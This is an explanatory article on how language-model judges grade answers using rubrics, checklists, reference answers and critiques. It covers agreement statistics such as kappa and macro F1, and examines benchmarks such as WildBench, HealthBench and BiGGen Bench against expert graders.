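# Rubrics, checklists, reference answers and critiques in grading by language-model judges

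## What is a language-model judge, and what can it be given to grade with?

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted or trained to grade or compare answers, usually from other language models. Developers use judges to decide whether a new version of a model improves on the old one, and researchers use them to score benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Some training methods also use judges' verdicts to choose the answers a model learns from.

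The practice began because open-ended answers are hard to grade automatically. A program can mark a multiple-choice test by matching letters, but a request for a travel blog post has many good answers and no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that such answers are hard to grade with fixed rules, and that older measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, which score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, also work badly. People can grade them, but they are slow and expensive. Language-model judges are now also used in fields where a wrong grade matters more. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, notes that models in health research now score responses against expert-written criteria.

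### Comparing two answers or scoring one

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score or a pass/fail verdict.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as models are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs for every question, and 63 models make 1,953. The judge's choice can also depend on the order of the two answers, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Single-answer grading avoids both problems, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences between answers and to give scores that shift more than pairwise preferences do when the judge model changes.

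How much this matters in practice is less clear. When GPT-4 graded the same answers in both formats, it picked the same winner in 97% of the cases where both formats produced one. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models as judges in four formats and found that scoring single answers generally ranked models better than comparing answers against one fixed opponent. GPT-4o was the notable exception.

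### One answer, graded with and without aids

Suppose a user asks why we have seasons, and wants at most three sentences that a ten-year-old could follow. A model replies: "Earth spins on a tilted axis, so each half of the planet leans towards the Sun for part of the year and away from it for the rest. Earth is also closest to the Sun in July, which makes summer hot." The first sentence is right. The second is false, since Earth is at its farthest from the Sun in early July. (The example is fictional, the judge's replies included.)

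With **no aid**, the prompt contains only the question, the answer and a general instruction to rate quality from 1 to 10. The judge returns an overall score of 8, which doesn't show whether it missed the mistake about July or noticed it and took off two points.

A **rubric** is a set of criteria or described score levels, often with points attached. Here the prompt also lists four criteria: the answer names the tilt of the axis (4 points), says that one hemisphere has summer while the other has winter (2 points), makes no false claim about distance from the Sun (3 points), and keeps to three simple sentences (1 point). The judge marks the first and last criteria as met and the other two as not met, so the answer scores 5 out of 10. An expert might well read the summer-and-winter point as implied and award it, and experts and judges often disagree in this way. This rubric is instance-specific,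 meaning it was written for this one prompt. A rubric can instead describe score levels, for example "3: gives the right cause but adds a false statement", and the judge picks the level that fits.

A **checklist** is a list of yes/no questions, usually without weights. For an answer about what causes the seasons, the questions might be: Does it mention the Earth's tilt? Does it avoid explaining the seasons by distance from the sun? Does it stay within three sentences? If the judge answers yes, no and yes, the score is two out of three. Without weights, giving the false explanation lowers the score by as much as writing a fourth sentence would.

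A **reference answer** is an answer, written by a person or a model, that is added to the prompt for the judge to treat as correct or good. The one in this example explains the tilt of Earth's axis and adds that Earth is farthest from the Sun in July. The judge compares the two answers, finds that they contradict each other and returns a score of 5.

**Critique before the verdict.** The prompt tells the judge to assess the answer in writing before scoring it, but adds no new facts. The judge returns a short paragraph, which may not name the error, and then a score. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the critique can influence the score only if it comes first.

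Rubrics, checklists and reference answers can supply information about the question that the judge lacks or would overlook, whereas the judge has to write a critique from the information it already has. All four also work in pairwise comparison, and evaluators often combine them. The default prompts that Zheng and colleagues published ask for a short explanation before the verdict, so a baseline judge with "no aid" in this literature may well write a brief critique.

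### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts or known facts, a process called meta-evaluation. The simplest measure is accuracy on labelled pairs, which is how often the judge picks the answer that researchers already know is the better of two. A judge that guessed at random would score about 50%.

For scores, many studies report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the expert's. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. Scores can correlate perfectly without ever matching, as when an expert gives three answers 2, 4 and 6 and a judge gives them 4, 6 and 8. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those passed a stricter test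 based on Cohen's kappa.

Kappa corrects agreement for the amount that two raters would reach by chance. Take 100 criteria that an expert and a judge have each marked met or not met. Both say met on 70, only the expert says met on 10, only the judge says met on 5, and neither does on 15. They agree on 85 of the 100. But the expert says met 80 times and the judge 75 times, and two raters who handed out their verdicts at random at those rates would both say met on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the criteria and both say not met on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Chance alone gives 65%. The formula is

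κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and so κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Macro F1 addresses the same problem differently. The F1 score for a label is twice the number of items on which both raters used it, divided by the total number of times the two used it. For "met" that is 140/155, or 0.90, and for "not met" it is 30/45, or 0.67. Macro F1 is the plain average, about 0.78. Raw agreement is highest because the 70 criteria that both raters marked as met dominate the count. Macro F1 is lower because it gives equal weight to "not met", the rarer verdict, where the raters agree less and the judge passed 5 of the 20 criteria that the expert had failed. Kappa is lowest because it discounts the 65 points of agreement expected by chance, which come mostly from both raters'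 frequent use of "met".

Other sets of 100 criteria show how far the measures can drift apart.

| Case | Both met | Only expert | Only judge | Neither | Agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 85% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Labels nearly balanced | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Almost everything met | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 85% | −0.07 | 0.46 |
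| Judge passes everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.44 |

Raw agreement is not enough on its own, because a judge that never fails anything still agrees with the expert four times in five, as the bottom row shows. The row above it shows that kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates, even though the raters match on most items. For this reason *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures.

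Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). In the worked example it also comes to 0.57. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, on which a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses it to measure a judge's agreement with itself over repeated runs. This consistency is necessary but says little about whether the judge grades well, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent.

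The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance in numerical scores that comes from real differences between the answers. In the version that requires absolute agreement, scores of 2, 4, 6 from one grader and 4, 6, 8 from the judge give only 0.67, because a third of the variance comes from the judge scoring every answer two points higher. Other versions ignore such a constant gap, so a study needs to state which one it used.

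### Criterion, answer and ranking

A judge can agree with people on a single criterion, on a whole answer, or on the ranking of models, but agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the others.

A judge's average agreement with humans can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models check chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for the three judges overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. Errors on individual criteria can also cancel out in the total score. If a judge wrongly fails one two-point criterion and wrongly passes another, the total is still correct.

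A ranking of models averages over many answers, so random errors largely cancel out and its accuracy depends on how the remaining errors are spread across models. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compares some judges to a very strict teacher who marks every student too low but still ranks the class correctly. Conversely, Gera and colleagues observe that a judge that makes few errors overall will misplace a model if most of those errors favour that model's answers.

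Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement with humans on single verdicts and on rankings, using the same data. Five judges from three companies re-judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. On single verdicts, kappa was between 0.05 and 0.30. On the ranking of nine models, Kendall's tau with the human ranking ran from 0.17 to 0.89. The best two judges put two of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the worst put 15. Yet the best two had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30. These low kappas need some caution, because each pair has only one user's vote, and the sample excludes pairs that users called ties, though judges could still call a tie. A high ranking correlation can also mislead. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding clearly better and clearly worse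 systems to a comparison raises the correlation, even if the judge cannot separate the leading ones.

### Surface biases

A surface bias is a change in verdict caused by a feature that should not count.

- Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever answer stands in a particular place, such as first.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content.
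- Style bias rewards presentation, for instance headings, lists or a confident tone.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own or its model family's answers too favourably, though Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also count judges that mark their own answers down.

Judges can also be lenient, tending to err towards passing answers or giving higher scores even when no surface feature sways them. Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence for a verdict when the judges share biases. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges can agree because they favour the same surface features, without converging on quality.

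### The 80% figure

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested how often GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences. Six models answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 chose the same winner as the human voters in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed in 81%. Papers still cite this result to justify using a language-model judge.

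The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans leaves out ties, including comparisons where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, so a rough correction for chance turns 85% into 0.70 and 66% into 0.49. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar drop for 21 newer judges on MT-Bench, from raw agreement of 79–85% to chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.38–0.51. They attribute the drop to the chance correction, but their raw figure leaves out human ties and their kappa apparently includes them. Correcting 85% for the one-third chance agreement they assume would still give a kappa above 0.75, so the treatment of ties probably explains much of the drop.

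Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, and developers mostly need a judge for the close cases.

A judge that matches human agreement on one dataset may not match it on another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that the best judge on PandaLM, a set of general pairwise comparisons, reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for humans. On a set of technical questions, the best judge reached 0.62 and humans 0.56. Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking a judge against human labels for each task before using it on that task.

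Finally, a judge that predicts people's preferences well may still fail to recognize which answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 approved wrong answers to mathematics questions that it could solve when asked separately. Norman and colleagues also ran their judges on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 84.1% and 84.9% on MT-Bench, but 66.4% and 96.4% on JudgeBench.

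## How does grading against a rubric or checklist written for one prompt work?

An instance-specific rubric or checklist, written before grading starts, describes what a good answer to one prompt should contain. Benchmarks use them in different ways. In WildBench, the judge reads a checklist and gives an overall verdict. In HealthBench, the judge grades each criterion separately and a program adds up the points. In BiGGen Bench, the rubric describes five levels and the judge picks the one that best fits the answer.

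### WildBench: a checklist as guidance

For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) took their test questions from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between chatbots and real users. They removed very short and very long queries, non-English and toxic text, near-duplicates, and conversations of more than five turns. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They reviewed a sample of 1,500 by hand and kept 1,024.

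Many of these queries contain several demands. One user asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words on how the G20 summit affects the global economy, with beautiful and poetic language, a lot of empirical data and some references to ancient Indian history.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists. Lin and colleagues combined the output of the two models, to reduce the influence of either one, into a list of five to ten questions per task, and people checked that the questions were clear and relevant. The list for the G20 essay includes these:

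- Does the essay contain more than 1,200 words?
- Does it include a significant amount of factual and empirical data?
- Does it include ancient Indian historical references?
- Does it have a clear and logical structure?

Most of the questions restate what the user asked for, though the one about structure adds a requirement that the user never mentioned.

GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge. It receives the conversation, the answer and the checklist, along with an instruction to use the checklist as a guide "but do not limit your assessment to the checklist". It writes an analysis before its verdict, so WildBench combines a checklist with a critique. The required output has no field for a yes or no to each checklist question, so the final score doesn't show which items the answer satisfied.

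In WB-Score, one of two scoring methods, the judge grades a single answer from 1 to 10, with a short description for each pair of scores. For instance, a 5 or 6 means a fair answer with some problems, such as factual errors. Lin and colleagues regard 5 as borderline acceptable, so they subtract 5 from each score, double the result and average over all tasks. This puts zero at the borderline and leaves the order of the models unchanged. The leaderboard seems to show ten times this average, so GPT-4o's 65.3 would correspond to a raw average of about 8.3.

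For **WB-Reward**, the judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. "Much better" earns 1 point, "slightly better" 0.5, a tie 0, "slightly worse" −0.5 and "much worse" −1. The judge repeats this with three baselines of different strength, because results against a single baseline can be noisy and biased. On a scale where 100 means "much better" every time, GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2 70B, for an average WB-Reward of 35.7. This method cost three to four times as much as WB-Score, which took about ten minutes and $5 per model.

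WB-Reward also has an optional rule against length bias. If the winning answer is only slightly better and is more than K characters longer than the loser, the result becomes a tie. For example, if K is 500, a 3,200-character answer that slightly beats a 2,500-character one loses its half point because it is 700 characters longer. The rule doesn't change "much better" verdicts or slight wins by shorter answers. Since it depends only on the margin and the character count, it applies whether the extra length is padding or useful detail.

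Lin and colleagues chose K = 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human rankings, but the gain was tiny. Across 14 models, adding the rule raised the Pearson correlation from 0.973 to 0.976 but lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.978 to 0.974. This is weak evidence that the rule corrects a bias. Even a larger gain would be weak evidence, because the people whose votes produced the human rankings may favour longer answers too.

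### What the correlations with Chatbot Arena show

WildBench's headline result is that WB-Reward and WB-Score have Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.95, respectively, with Chatbot Arena's ratings for difficult English prompts from May 2024. Both figures cover only the six highest-ranked models in the comparison. Lin and colleagues focus on these because new models are likely to compete with the best existing ones, but six data points are few for estimating a correlation.

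| Measure | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, no length rule | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| Average answer length | 0.472 | 0.554 |

The benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 also use a language-model judge. AlpacaEval gives its judge no checklist, but over all 14 models it correlates with Chatbot Arena slightly better than WB-Score does. Even the average length of a model's answers, which requires no judge, has a correlation of 0.55 with Chatbot Arena.

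These correlations don't show what the checklist contributed, because WildBench also differs from other benchmarks in its tasks, judge prompt and choice of opponents, any of which could bring its ranking closer to the human one. Its tasks come from real users, as Chatbot Arena's do, which might explain part of the match. Averaging over 1,024 tasks also cancels out many of the judge's errors on single answers. Isolating the checklist's effect requires removing it and leaving everything else the same. Lin and colleagues ran this test for WB-Score and found that the checklist gave a small gain.

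### HealthBench: a verdict on every criterion

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health conversations, in May 2025, with a paper by Arora and colleagues. Its rubrics came from doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on training health models with rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

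Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, never zero. Positive points reward what a good answer should include, and negative points penalise errors and unsafe advice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of those criteria described something to avoid. The physicians' rubrics also emphasise coverage. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, classes 39% of the criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy and 8% under communication quality.

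The judge receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". It grades each criterion in a separate call, so an answer with 11 criteria needs 11 calls. For a negative criterion, "met" means the answer contains the fault. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and reported that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

A program then calculates the score for the conversation:

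score = points of all criteria met, negative ones included / sum of all positive points in the rubric

Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain and a model replies: "Call an ambulance now. You are having a heart attack." The rubric has four criteria, and the judge makes one mistake. It reasons that someone who calls an ambulance will not drive, and credits the answer with a warning that it never gave. (The case is invented.)

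| Criterion | Points | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Met | Met |
| Tells the user not to drive to hospital | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| States an unconfirmed diagnosis as certain | −8 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | **5/20 = 0.25** | **12/20 = 0.60** |

The positive points add up to 20. The correct total is 10 + 3 − 8 = 5, which gives a score of 5/20 = 0.25. Wrongly crediting the warning adds 7 points and raises the score to 0.60. A single wrong verdict can therefore more than double a score when the rubric is short and the criterion is worth many points. In a rubric with 60 positive points, the same mistake would add about 0.12.

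A model's overall score is the average of its scores on all conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out that each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. A single conversation can score below zero. For example, a reply to the chest-pain question that only stated a diagnosis as certain would get −8/20, or −0.40. The official method limits the final average to the range from 0 to 1, but not the individual scores. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging, which gives the model a higher average. Two conversations that score −0.40 and 0.60 average 0.10 under the official method and 0.30 under the pseudocode.

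Thirty-four of the criteria recur across many conversations instead of being written for one. They describe important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, and OpenAI collected the 3,671 conversations they apply to in a subset called HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI also built a test that compares the judge's verdicts with physicians' on more than 60,000 examples.

The formula lets good points make up for bad ones and sets no minimum. If the chest-pain answer had included the warning about driving, it would have earned 0.60 despite its false certainty. *ClinConsensus* is stricter. Every case has 30 criteria, and an answer gets no credit if it falls below a threshold of ten, which the designers calibrated with physicians.

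### BiGGen Bench: a description for each score

Rubrics that describe each score go back at least to *Prometheus* (2023), which paired each criterion with descriptions for scores from 1 to 5. BiGGen Bench (2025) applies this format to individual prompts. People wrote and edited a separate rubric for every prompt in the benchmark, according to *SPRI* (2025).

For the chest-pain question, the criterion might be whether the answer gets the user to emergency care safely, with these levels (also invented):

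1. Tells the user to wait and see.
2. Suggests an ordinary doctor's appointment.
3. Recommends emergency care but doesn't say how to get there.
4. Tells the user to call an ambulance, with one omission or one unsupported claim.
5. Tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive, and makes no unsupported claim.

The answer from the previous example has both an omission and an unsupported claim. It is too flawed to fit the description of level 4, but the description of level 3 doesn't fit it either, so the judge has to choose the closest match. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a judge audit that includes BiGGen Bench, uses a prompt that instructs the judge to do this and to give a 5 only to answers with no notable flaw.

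In the BiGGen Bench prompt that *INFERENCEDYNAMICS* (2025) reproduces, the judge sees a rubric and a reference answer that would score 5 points, and it has to write a critique before it gives a score. A judge's accuracy on this benchmark thus reflects all three together.

### Weights, calls and omissions

| | WildBench | HealthBench | BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much each point matters? | The judge, case by case | Physicians, in advance | The rubric's writers, through the level descriptions |
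| Judge calls | One per answer, or one per pair | One per criterion | One per answer |
| What does the judge return? | A score or preference, with an analysis | Met or not met, for each criterion | A level from 1 to 5, with feedback |
| What does the score leave out? | Which checklist items the answer satisfied | Anything that no criterion mentions | Anything outside the criterion, and differences within a level |

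In WildBench, the judge can treat a missing word count as trivial in one essay and decisive in the next, and the output doesn't record how much weight the judge gave it. HealthBench fixes the weights, so anyone who disagrees with a score can trace it to a particular verdict or point value. However, one run of the full benchmark takes 48,562 calls, one for each criterion, compared with 1,024 for WB-Score. In BiGGen Bench, the rubric writers describe in words which combination of faults separates a 3 from a 4, but the judge has to interpret any combination they didn't foresee.

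The HealthBench design has a more serious limitation when an answer contains an error that the physicians didn't anticipate. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors affect the score. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to a sample of 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, leaving the rest unchanged. A judge then graded both versions against the same rubric.

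The most common result was a tie. In one pair, the altered answer recommended a dose a hundred times too high, and the two scores were indistinguishable. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so a rubric that could not separate the answers would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599. The original scored higher in most comparisons for only three of the 13 types of error. Two other judge models also produced mostly ties, which suggests that the failure to separate the answers comes largely from the rubrics. Criteria written for one question got 0.61, against 0.54 for criteria shared across questions, but they helped only when they mentioned the specific fact the error had changed.

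These errors were artificial, and not all of them would harm a patient. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. They mostly agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could do so, and the rubrics were among the worst at catching these two kinds of error.

In principle, a judge with WildBench's instructions could mark an answer down for a dangerous dose that was not on its checklist. Whether it would do so depends on its medical knowledge. Farrow and colleagues did not test that design.

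### How researchers use and revise HealthBench in 2026

Researchers now use HealthBench with different judges. *Does the Citation Matter?* kept GPT-4.1, while Inspect Evals uses the cheaper GPT-4o mini by default. With that judge and a sample of 250 conversations, Inspect Evals reported a score of 0.505 for o3 in December 2025, compared with the 0.60 OpenAI had published. A further replication in February 2026 found larger differences on two subsets. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of the published 0.02. On the consensus criteria, o1's error rate was 0.20 instead of 0.08. The judge may not be the only cause, since the samples were also smaller, but scores from different set-ups are not interchangeable.

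OpenAI has also released a successor for clinicians, *HealthBench Professional*, which covers tasks they bring to ChatGPT in care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. Scoring now adjusts for answer length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this adjustment to each grade before averaging. The new rubrics average 2.16 criteria per question in Farrow and colleagues' data, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench. Fewer criteria leave more room for errors that no criterion anticipates, and in the error-insertion test the new benchmark separated original from altered answers barely better than chance.

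In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. A language model drafted the changes, and physicians selected, corrected and reviewed them. The team then graded answers from 18 models against both the adapted rubrics and a plain machine translation of the originals.

One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil. The translated rubric gave 9 points for naming Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers earned them, because a sensible answer to a Japanese user names Japan's number, 119. With the adapted rubric, 48 of the 54 answers earned the points. The score for one unchanged answer by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

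Hisada and colleagues looked at the 44 cases where only the criteria differed, to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the conversation. The judge changed its verdict on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, but also on 7.3% of the criteria that were identical in both versions, so part of the difference is noise. Across the full set, the ranking of the 18 models still stayed much the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 between the two versions.

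More than a third of the problems that the team corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics, not from translation. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for telling the user to stop a medication, so an answer that gave this advice lost 3 points overall, whether or not the advice was right. Hisada and colleagues attribute such contradictions to several physicians writing criteria for the same conversation without reconciling them. Their sample is under 2% of HealthBench, too small to show how common these defects are in the rest. However, even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would reproduce the defects in its scores.

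## Do judges apply a rubric's criteria as experts do?

A rubric lists what to look for, but the judge still has to decide whether an answer contains it. In medicine, law and finance, good judges agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does. In other tests, judges were far stricter or more lenient than the people they were meant to match.

### GPT-4.1 against physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data OpenAI used to test its HealthBench judge. In that data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Nearly every case has verdicts from two physicians, and a few have up to five. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time.

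GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts. A judge that randomly marked 77% of the criteria as met would get 0.50. *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained 0.707 in an independent rerun on 3,000 of the cases.

Physicians do no better against each other than GPT-4.1's score of 0.709. They split on 22.5% of the cases. Almost all cases have two graders, so two physicians agree about 78% of the time, compared with 65% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36 and a macro F1 of roughly 0.68. These figures support OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

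The physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking missing context (30% of cases) and emergency referrals (26%), and least on those about hedging (19%). According to secondary summaries of OpenAI's paper, GPT-4.1 ranked between the 51st and 88th percentile of physicians in how well its grades agreed with those of other physicians, depending on the theme of the conversation.

This test covers only the 34 criteria that recur across conversations. In the set that *Does the Citation Matter?* graded, 85% of the criteria were written for a single conversation, and OpenAI's test provides little evidence about those. Hisada and colleagues got a less favourable result in a small check of 412 answer-criterion pairs from OpenAI's test. Judges reached a macro F1 of about 0.67 against the physicians, compared with 0.73 between physicians.

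### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found that some physicians being stricter than others explains little of their disagreement. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explains more of the variation in verdicts (15.8%), but at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion barely helped predict which cases physicians would disagree on.

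The other 82% of the variation in verdicts is from case to case, and Borgohain and Mariathas's model leaves it unexplained. It includes real differences between good and bad answers and any inconsistency in one physician's grading from day to day, so their conclusion that the limit on agreement is "largely structural" goes further than their figures support.

They also found that when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high as in a clear conversation. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark designers might therefore reduce disagreement by writing clearer test cases, but only slightly, since this factor explains about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

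### Lawyers and finance professionals

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a benchmark of 1,100 questions in law and finance. The 182 professionals who wrote the questions also wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each. Every criterion had to cover only one point, contain all the information needed to apply it, and be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict.

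To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks. They compared each model's grades with each expert's and averaged the results.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

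GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so neither the models nor the expert did clearly better on this test. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse, so a judge's agreement with experts depends on the model as well as the rubric. However, Inspect Evals tried three small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on HealthBench's test and found no significant difference.

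Experts agreed more here than in HealthBench (a kappa of 0.59 versus roughly 0.36). The rules for writing criteria may partly explain this. Borgohain and Mariathas used three models to classify HealthBench's shared criteria. The models classified most of them as requiring a value judgment, and physicians disagreed slightly more often on those. But the subjects and the answers also differ, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

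### What "as good as another expert" means

A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other could replace one of them without making the verdicts less consistent, but it could still be wrong as often as they are. If every criterion has a correct verdict, at least one physician was wrong in each of the 22.5% of HealthBench cases where physicians disagreed.

Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can score, but the limit is higher than the experts' agreement with each other. If two physicians agree on 78% of cases, a judge that gave their shared verdict on those cases and sided with one or the other on the rest would agree with each of them 89% of the time on average. Matching a second expert is therefore a useful benchmark, but a better judge could exceed it.

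The comparison is also easy to get wrong. A judge looks better against an average of several people's scores than against one person's, because the average is less noisy. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) report that on one criterion, their judges had an average correlation of 0.42 with individual raters, while two raters had 0.47 with each other. Against the mean of three raters, the same judges reached 0.52 and would have appeared to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

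The same problem arises when experts settle verdicts by discussion. In Hisada and colleagues' study, two physicians' verdicts agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.76, but at 0.86 and 0.90 with the final verdicts, which drew on the physicians' own.

A fairer test holds one expert out and compares both that expert and the judge with the remaining experts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this for its physicians. Three senior physicians graded 159 answers, and the researchers compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements between those two. They accepted the judge if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro F1 included the physicians' mean score.

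Both conditions are lenient. With only three physicians, the lower quartile is close to the worst score. The second condition becomes easier to meet as the sample shrinks, because smaller samples give wider intervals.

### Research plans: judges stricter than experts

The agreement found in HealthBench and PRBench does not hold for every rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics of ten criteria that other models had extracted from published papers. Three experts graded each of 100 pairs of machine-learning plans, one from the original model and one from the trained model. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also graded them.

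The judges agreed 89–98% of the time when most of the experts marked a criterion as not met, but only 22–49% of the time when most of the experts marked it as met. Kappa was between 0.10 and 0.25.

A judge that failed every criterion would confirm 100% of the violations, so the high figure for violations is less impressive than it looks. For the original model's plans, the published rates imply that the expert majority passed about 78% of the criteria and GPT-5 about 18%.

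Much of the gap probably arises because judges and experts understood "met" differently. The grading prompt told judges to pass a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as giving enough detail, having no overlooked flaws and avoiding unnecessary cost. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. Goel and colleagues also attribute the gap to how each side treated partly met criteria.

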